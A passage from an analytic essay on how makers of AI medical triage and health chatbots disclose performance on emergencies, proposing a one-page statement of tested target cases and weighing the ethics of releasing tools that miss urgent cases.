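| GPT-5.3 Instant | 49.6 | 20.2 | 94.6 | 32.9 |
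| GPT-5.5 Instant | 51.4 | 22.9 | 94.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.3 | 28.7 | 94.8 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.0 | 31.4 | 95.5 | 54.0 |

These are totals over many kinds of conversation, so a high total can include poor results on one kind. The Consensus version, which uses only criteria that physicians broadly agreed on, looks the most reassuring. If a tenth of its conversations were emergencies, a model could score 47 on those and 100 on the rest and still total 94.7.

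OpenAI could easily provide more detail. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations in seven areas, including emergencies (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 2025). The paper that introduced the benchmark put 482 conversations under emergency referrals and gave models a separate score for them. The health table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again gives only totals. An emergency score for each new model would be a clear improvement, although it wouldn't show the share of emergencies a model misses, because the score also reflects qualities such as clear communication.

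Readers can also struggle to match a claim to a model version. In June, OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Instant as comparable to its frontier "Thinking" models on its most challenging health evaluations. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, had reported a score of 38.4 on HealthBench Professional, and the Astra card reports 51.8 for the larger GPT-5.5 model. An update to GPT-5.5 Instant in June, which the August card mentions, probably explains most of the difference, but readers have to piece that together from several documents.

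The system cards do include poor results and corrections. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the model it was replacing in simulated conversations about self-harm, but said live testing had shown no increase in undesirable responses. In September, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores after finding a misconfigured test, and recorded the change in a dated log. A company that discloses this in a system card could also include a line about emergencies on its launch page.

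### Microsoft, Google and Anthropic

Microsoft puts more weight on process in its material on Copilot Health, its chatbot for health questions and medical records. *Introducing Copilot Health* describes an external panel of over 230 physicians from more than 24 countries, and a later Microsoft page gives the number as over 250. Microsoft's *Our values in operation* describes a phased release that lets the company learn from real users. Microsoft's Dominic King told Healthcare Dive that triage errors like those in the ChatGPT Health study were a serious concern. All of this is sensible, but buyers can't tell from the size of a panel how often the product misses a heart attack.

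Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for a service separate from Copilot Health, which healthcare organisations use to build their own chatbots, describes safeguards that check each generated answer for evidence, its source and clinical codes. An answer can pass all those checks and still lead someone to see a doctor a day too late. The detailed results that King and Nori reported for Microsoft's MAI-DxO don't apply to Copilot Health.

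Google states limits more precisely for MedGemma, a family of medical models that other developers can build on. According to InfoQ (2025), Google does not intend developers to use MedGemma in clinical care without further validation and adaptation. The same article describes a clinician who gave one version a chest X-ray from a patient with confirmed tuberculosis and received a normal reading. One X-ray can't establish an error rate, but it shows why the restriction matters. In the *MedGemma 1.5 model card*, Google discloses that it has not evaluated or optimised the model for "multi-turn" use, meaning conversations with several exchanges. This disclosure is useful to anyone planning a triage chatbot, because they will have to test multi-turn use themselves.

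Anthropic promotes Claude for Healthcare partly for sorting patients' messages, as Fierce Healthcare's *Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare to turbocharge AI efficiency at health systems* reports. Healthcare Digital's *A Guide to Anthropic's New AI Model for Healthcare Support* describes this as "identifying what needs urgent action", so urgent messages are among the cases it is meant to handle. Anthropic's *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences* (2026) names tests that include medical calculations, tasks for medical agents and problems in biology. A model could do very well on all of these and still miss an urgent message in a full inbox.

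Anthropic also uses HealthBench. According to a reader's summary of its June 2026 system card, posted in Hacker News' *System Card*, Claude Mythos 5 scored 66.0% on HealthBench Professional. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 with OpenAI's adjustment for length and 68.2 without it, so which model looks better depends on whether Anthropic also adjusted its score. Companies need to state how they calculated their totals, even when they use the same benchmark.

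### A one-page statement

A developer could put the essential facts about target cases on one page. The example below does this for the invented triage tool advertised for heart attacks, using the earlier test on 100 heart attacks and some additional invented details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Promoted use | Deciding whether callers with a possible heart attack need to go to hospital, day or night |
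| Target cases tested | 100 heart attacks, from recordings of daytime calls to two ambulance services |
| Result | Caught 77% (95% interval: 68–86%), weighted to match real callers; sent 12% of 1,000 other callers to hospital |
| Comparator | Nurses judging the same calls caught 85% (76–94%) and sent 9% of other callers to hospital |
| Worst known group | Heart attacks without chest pain: caught 10 of 20 (30–70%) |
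| Not tested | Night calls, drunk callers, people phoning for somebody else |
| Version and date | Version 3.2, March 2026; version 3.4, now on sale, not tested |
| Who ran the test | The maker; nobody outside the company has repeated it |

The separate lines for the worst known group and for what the maker did not test let a buyer distinguish a measured weakness from a gap in the evidence. The intervals for the tool and the nurses overlap, so the buyer can't be sure that the nurses are better. But the buyer can see that the maker has no evidence that the tool is better, and no evidence about how it performs at night.

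The statement should appear beside the claim and be equally easy to notice. On a web page, it should be on the same screen in similar type, not behind a link at the bottom. An advertisement with little space could carry a short version: "Caught 77% of heart attacks in our test. Nurses caught 85%. Not tested at night." For Emergency Companion, the statement beside the man clutching his chest would be "Emergencies tested: none". NOAA came close to this standard by mentioning its AI model's weaker forecasts of storm intensity in the launch announcement.

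### Will anyone read it?

People ignore most fine print. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to software shops' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. If the disclosure statement becomes another document behind a link, people will probably open it no more often.

A short table next to an advertisement can help people understand what a product does. In two randomised trials published in 2009, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch showed people real drug advertisements. One group saw them with the usual page of small print, and the other with a "drug facts box" that gave the benefits and side effects in numbers. When asked to choose between two heartburn drugs, 68% of those who saw the box picked the more effective one, compared with 31% of the others. For a statin, 72% of those who saw the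 box correctly stated the size of the benefit, compared with 9% of the others. The effect would be smaller in ordinary life, because the participants were answering a researcher's questions rather than shopping.

Experience with an AI system may also weaken the effect of a printed figure. Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach (2019) found that both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected how much they trusted it. This is a particular problem when target cases are rare, because someone who has received fifty good answers about colds and rashes may have forgotten the disclosure about heart attacks by the time they need it. A triage app should therefore repeat that disclosure when a user reports chest pain, although it can do so only if it recognises the symptom.

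Disclosure can also change what sellers do, even if few users read it. Siyi Shangguan and colleagues (2019) combined studies of food labelling and found that labels reduced consumers' energy intake by about 7%, while manufacturers cut the trans fat in their products by about 64%. Makers of triage tools might likewise improve their products if they had to print "10 of 20". Hospitals and other professional buyers also have more reason to read a table than food shoppers do.

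There is less evidence about AI documentation. Liang, Rajani and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads rose moderately. This gives developers some reason to write cards, but more downloads don't mean that people chose better models for their purposes. None of these experiments tested a statement about target cases, and someone should test one before regulators require them.

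### Liability and gaming

A company's lawyers may reasonably object that the statement would help people who sue. A caller whose heart attack the tool missed could cite "10 of 20" as proof that the maker knew. But silence doesn't prevent lawsuits either. According to The Next Web, a Florida pastor sued OpenAI days before the July launch, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had led him to delay care for a near-fatal blood clot in the lung. A clear warning can also help a company's defence by showing that the user or the hospital knew the risk.

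The larger difficulty is competition, because a company that publishes a figure of 77% may lose sales to a rival that publishes nothing. Large buyers could solve this without a new law. If a health service required the statement with every bid, a company that had never tested its tool on heart attacks would have to write "none", so not testing would no longer be the safer commercial choice.

Companies could still game the statement by testing textbook heart attacks or choosing the easiest hospital. Stating where the cases came from makes this easier to spot, but an outside body should draw up the list of case types, as the presidential council in effect did for DNA mixtures. Companies might also narrow their promotion to what they had already tested. That would often be a good result, because promoting a system for minor complaints is better than promoting it for emergencies without evidence.

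Disclosure might also lead some companies to exaggerate more. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) ran an experiment in which advisers helped people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this conflict of interest, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. A seller that has printed its miss rate may similarly feel free to use a more dramatic picture, so the rules on deceptive advertising would still have to apply to the picture.

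### Models without a single purpose

General-purpose models are harder to cover because nobody could list every use of ChatGPT or Claude, let alone test them all, so developers should only have to publish a statement for the uses they promote. OpenAI promotes GPT-5.5 Instant for recognising when people need urgent care, so it should publish a statement on urgent care. It doesn't need one on identifying mushrooms unless it advertises that too.

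This works less well for sweeping claims. "Better than clinician level" covers every patient and every task, so the results would never fit on a page. The company should either name the tasks on which it has beaten clinicians or drop the phrase. Some companies would respond by making their promotion too vague to identify a target case. A statement tied to claims can't prevent that, though vague advertising is also less likely to persuade someone with chest pain to rely on the product.

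### Versions that change every month

Published results go out of date because developers update their models frequently. OpenAI published its card for GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May 2026, updated the model in June, promoted its recognition of urgent cases on 23 July and replaced it on 6 August. In those three months, a randomised trial with patients would barely have started recruiting.

Automated tests are much quicker than studies with real users, and OpenAI already publishes HealthBench scores with its major releases. A developer could keep a private set of target cases and run it on each new version before release, adding new cases regularly so that the model doesn't learn to pass the set. Studies with real users could follow about once a year. Their results would stay on the page under the version they tested, because an old result is still some evidence about a similar model. If the developer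 releases an update without rerunning even the automated test, the statement should carry the words "version now on sale: not tested" until the test is run.

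## Is it ever right to offer a system for the cases it handles worst?

A company could print "caught 10 of 20" beside its advertisement and still have to decide whether to sell the tool at all. The usual defence is that a flawed tool is better than nothing. The argument has three premises:

1. Some people have no doctor, forecaster or image analyst to turn to when they need one.
2. A system that is weak on its target cases may still do better than whatever those people have now.
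3. Full evidence takes a long time to gather, and people die in the meantime.

People in global health have long argued over this question. *Quality of care* notes that some consider less effective care acceptable if the alternative is no care. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that patients can claim AI tools as part of their right to health, but only where the tools significantly improve outcomes, because poor care may be worse than none.

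### Who has nobody else to ask?

*AI as a Healthcare Ally* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that seven in ten American health conversations with ChatGPT took place outside clinic hours, and that people more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital sent over 580,000 health messages a week. These often-quoted access figures describe ChatGPT as a whole, although DHInsights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) presents them as figures for ChatGPT Health.

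Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI defines clinic hours as 8am to 5pm, so 62.5% of questions would fall outside those hours if people asked them evenly around the clock. Someone who asked a question at 9pm may also still have had somebody to phone.

The figure for remote areas counts messages, not people. OpenAI's table of these messages by state is labelled "a sample month", but its total of about 555,000 is less than the text gives for a single week, so one of the two is probably mislabelled. The percentages OpenAI gives for each state add up to only 46%, so each is probably the share of that state's health messages that came from remote areas. If so, the share was about 4% in Wyoming, which ranked first, and 0.16% in California.

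People can live near a hospital and still be unable to afford care or get an appointment. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 19% of Americans who had used AI for health advice gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Far more (65%) wanted a quick answer. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that lower-income adults were less likely to use chatbots for health than upper-income adults (28% compared with 48%).

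The first premise is therefore true of perhaps one user in five. That is a lot of people, but a company that releases a tool to everyone also has to consider the other users.

### A thousand emergencies

Suppose 1,000 people have medical emergencies. Without the tool, 600 of them seek care in time and 400 stay at home. The tool can prompt some of the 400 to go, but it can also wrongly reassure some of the 600:

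people who seek care = 600 × (1 − share wrongly reassured) + 400 × share prompted to go

| | Wrongly reassured | Prompted to go | Seek care in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | – | 600 |
| Helpful tool | 10% of the 600 | 70% of the 400 | 540 + 280 = 820 |
| Harmful tool | 50% of the 600 | 20% of the 400 | 300 + 80 = 380 |

Which of these outcomes occurs depends on how many people would have sought care anyway, how many of them decide not to because of the tool, and how many of the others seek care because of it. The last two numbers depend on both the tool's sensitivity and people's willingness to follow its advice.

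The example also shows a gap in the argument about waiting. For every 1,000 emergencies, withholding the helpful tool means that 220 people miss timely care, and so does releasing the harmful one. Delay leads to deaths only if the tool is helpful, and the evidence is supposed to establish whether it is.

### How people respond to the advice

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of influence in a randomised trial. Six hundred people in Germany each read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom-checking app Ada, and chose again.

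Wrong advice overturned a correct choice in 8 of 29 cases (28%) with Ada and 14 of 36 (39%) with ChatGPT. Correct advice from Ada fixed a wrong choice in 63 of 170 cases (37%). For ChatGPT, the paper reports 57%, but its count of 38 out of 52 would be 73%, so that result is unclear.

We can use Ada's rates to estimate the effect of a tool that misses half of all emergencies. The effect depends heavily on where people live.

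| Invented setting | Seek care without the tool | Seek care with it | Sensitivity needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote village | 100 of 1,000 | 253 | 8% |
| The example above | 600 of 1,000 | 591 | 53% |
| City with a good emergency line | 900 of 1,000 | 794 | 87% |

The same tool more than doubles the number of villagers who seek care and keeps over 100 city residents at home. Whether it is right to offer a tool can therefore depend on where it is used. But the benefit to villagers depends on their being able to reach care, and advice to go to hospital does little for someone whose nearest hospital is a day away.

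These are rough estimates. The rates come from cases of every level of urgency, and the participants were not ill and saw only a page of results. The table also assumes that the tool is equally sensitive whether or not people suspect an emergency, but those who don't may have subtler symptoms that the tool is also more likely to miss.

Results from the trial's few emergencies suggest a benefit. The share of participants who recognised them rose from 64% to 82% with Ada and from 68% to 91% with ChatGPT. But the percentages imply only about 22 answers in each group, and neither rise was statistically significant. In the Oxford trial, chatbot users did no better than the control group.

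An established service isn't automatically better than a chatbot. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) compared two general chatbots with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, Britain's public advice service. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies and the NHS checker rated one as less urgent than it was, but five emergencies are far too few to rank the three systems.

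Outside medicine, the alternative to using the system can be very simple. A flood model that misses half of all record floods could help a town with no forecaster, as long as residents keep watching the river. If they stop watching because no flood is predicted, they may be worse off than before. Wrongly flagging a real war photograph as fake can likewise be worse than giving no verdict.

### Delayed care in real life

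Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 14% of the recent users of AI for health they surveyed had skipped a visit to a provider because of AI advice, while 22% said AI had helped them identify a problem earlier. They estimate that about 14 million adults skipped a visit. That looks too high, since about a quarter of adults have used AI for health, and 14% of that group would be closer to 9 million.

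*Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a Saudi survey by Alateeq, Alruhaimi and colleagues (2026), found that 22.3% of users had postponed a visit because AI reassured them and 25.3% had sought care because AI advised it. A British survey commissioned by an insurer, described in Workplace Insight's *People are using AI tools to self-diagnose*, found that 59% of people who checked symptoms with a chatbot had delayed seeing a professional. Neither survey established whether the visits were necessary, so we can't tell how often people benefited by skipping an appointment for something like a cold and how often they put off care for something that could be fatal, like a heart attack.

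Individual cases show that the prompting effect is real. *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction* describes a man having a heart attack, with chest discomfort, toothache and a cold sweat, who hesitated to seek help until he consulted an AI system. Doctors are more likely to write up a case like this than one in which the patient stayed at home, so such reports can't show which effect is more common.

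The best experiment with real patients is *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which randomly offered patients at a Chinese hospital a chatbot before their appointments and covered more than 10,000 visits. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, but the offer alone reduced the share of visits ending in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points and raised the share with diagnostic tests by 2.7 points. Short-term outcomes were no worse. This is strong evidence that AI advice changes care, but everyone in the study already had an appointment, so it couldn't measure how often a chatbot persuades people not to make one.

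### When a cheap tool replaces something better

A tool can be better than nothing and still leave people worse off if it displaces a better service. Suppose a nurse phone line would get 900 of the 1,000 people to care in time, while the helpful tool gets 820. If a region decides not to run the phone line because it already has the tool, 80 fewer people get to care in time.

Some critics fear that this will happen in rural America. Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency for Medicare and Medicaid, has called AI avatars the best way to help some rural communities, according to Michigan Public's *Dr. Oz pushes AI avatars as a fix for rural health care* (2026). Carrie Henning-Smith, a rural health researcher at the University of Minnesota, objected that this would create a "two-tiered system" and use rural people as "guinea pigs". She also pointed out that a local nurse's salary stays in the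 town, while payments for software leave it.

So far, displacement is more a reasonable fear than a documented effect. More than 190 American rural hospitals closed between 2005 and early 2024, mostly before people had health chatbots, so AI can't be the main cause. OpenAI also says AI will not by itself reopen a closed hospital. But displacement could easily go unnoticed. KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* found that many states receiving federal money for rural health planned to record only how widely providers adopted AI, not patient outcomes.

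Money spent on AI also can't be spent on other services. *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa* found no randomised African study in which an AI tool had improved patients' health, which fits the results from Penda Health in Kenya. It recommends weighing AI against expanding cheaper methods that already work, and argues that AI is most useful where it relieves a specific shortage, such as a lack of radiologists to screen for tuberculosis.

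### Staged release, restricted use and monitoring

In *Keeping Patients First* (2026), OpenAI proposes a form of staged release, with supervised, time-limited trials in clinical settings that a regulator can suspend. It wants regulators to judge general-purpose medical AI on representative scenarios and monitoring after release, without "exhaustive condition-by-condition submissions". A company could still test the few conditions it advertises. The proposed trials would cover only tools that health providers adopt, not a chatbot that people use at home.

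Others would restrict what AI may do. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) found that therapy chatbots failed to recognise some crises. It argues that language models should not replace therapists, even though more people need access to care. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports that several American states restrict or prohibit AI therapy without professional oversight. Oz's agency also says it supports AI tools under clinical oversight.

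Supervision has a drawback if clinicians are scarce or if AI does better without them. Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician, and Vinod Khosla, a technology investor, argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, urges caution, citing medicine's long experience of trying to measure and improve quality. Even if Emanuel and Khosla are right about care on average, supervision could be worthwhile for the emergencies a particular product handles badly.

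Developers could instead allow a triage tool to tell people to seek care but never to wait. It would then wrongly reassure far fewer of the 600. If it wrongly reassured none of them, a total of 680 people would seek care even with the harmful tool, which prompts only 20% of the 400. Some users might still take the absence of a warning as reassurance, and the tool might send too many people with minor complaints to crowded emergency departments.

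The Mount Sinai researchers who tested ChatGPT Health call for independent monitoring after release, because updates can change a product's performance. Monitoring is most useful when the company also randomises access for a time. With about 100 emergencies in each group, a comparison would have roughly a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as either of the invented ones. If 1% of users have an emergency, the comparison would need about 10,000 users per group and access to their hospital records. A company with millions of users could do this in weeks, so it rarely has to choose between releasing to everyone immediately and waiting years.

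A randomised trial is fair while nobody knows whether the tool helps. Before the trial, the company should decide what result would make it withdraw the tool.

### Consent when users cannot judge the risk

Telling users that a tool is imperfect isn't enough for meaningful consent, because they can't know which answers are wrong. One person interviewed by Kopka and colleagues trusted Ada because it used a database "that doesn't lie". Scepticism doesn't reliably protect people either. In the survey by Raynes and Maese, only 4% of users strongly trusted AI's health information, yet 14% had skipped a medical visit because of that information.

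Users need to see the tool's miss rate, and how it compares with the alternative, before they are frightened or in pain. The tool should still show an emergency number when it advises waiting. Most people can't weigh miss rates for every product, so an independent body should first judge whether the tool is likely to help people in their situation, much as an ethics committee does before a medical trial.

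People without a doctor may reasonably accept a tool that a wealthier person would refuse, and withholding it to protect them could leave them with nothing. Henning-Smith wondered whether Oz would want an avatar to treat his own family. That question is a good way to judge whether a service is equal, but it doesn't work well for judging whether the service helps people who have no doctor, because his family has other options. Still, a company can't treat acceptance by people who had no alternative as proof that the tool is good enough.

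Some of the people these systems affect have no say in whether they are used. A family asleep in an earthquake zone hasn't agreed to rely on Google's alerts, and the relatives of someone in a war photograph haven't agreed to have it run through a detector. A warning in the terms of service doesn't mean they have consented, so the decision to release such systems has to be based on evidence that they do more good than harm.
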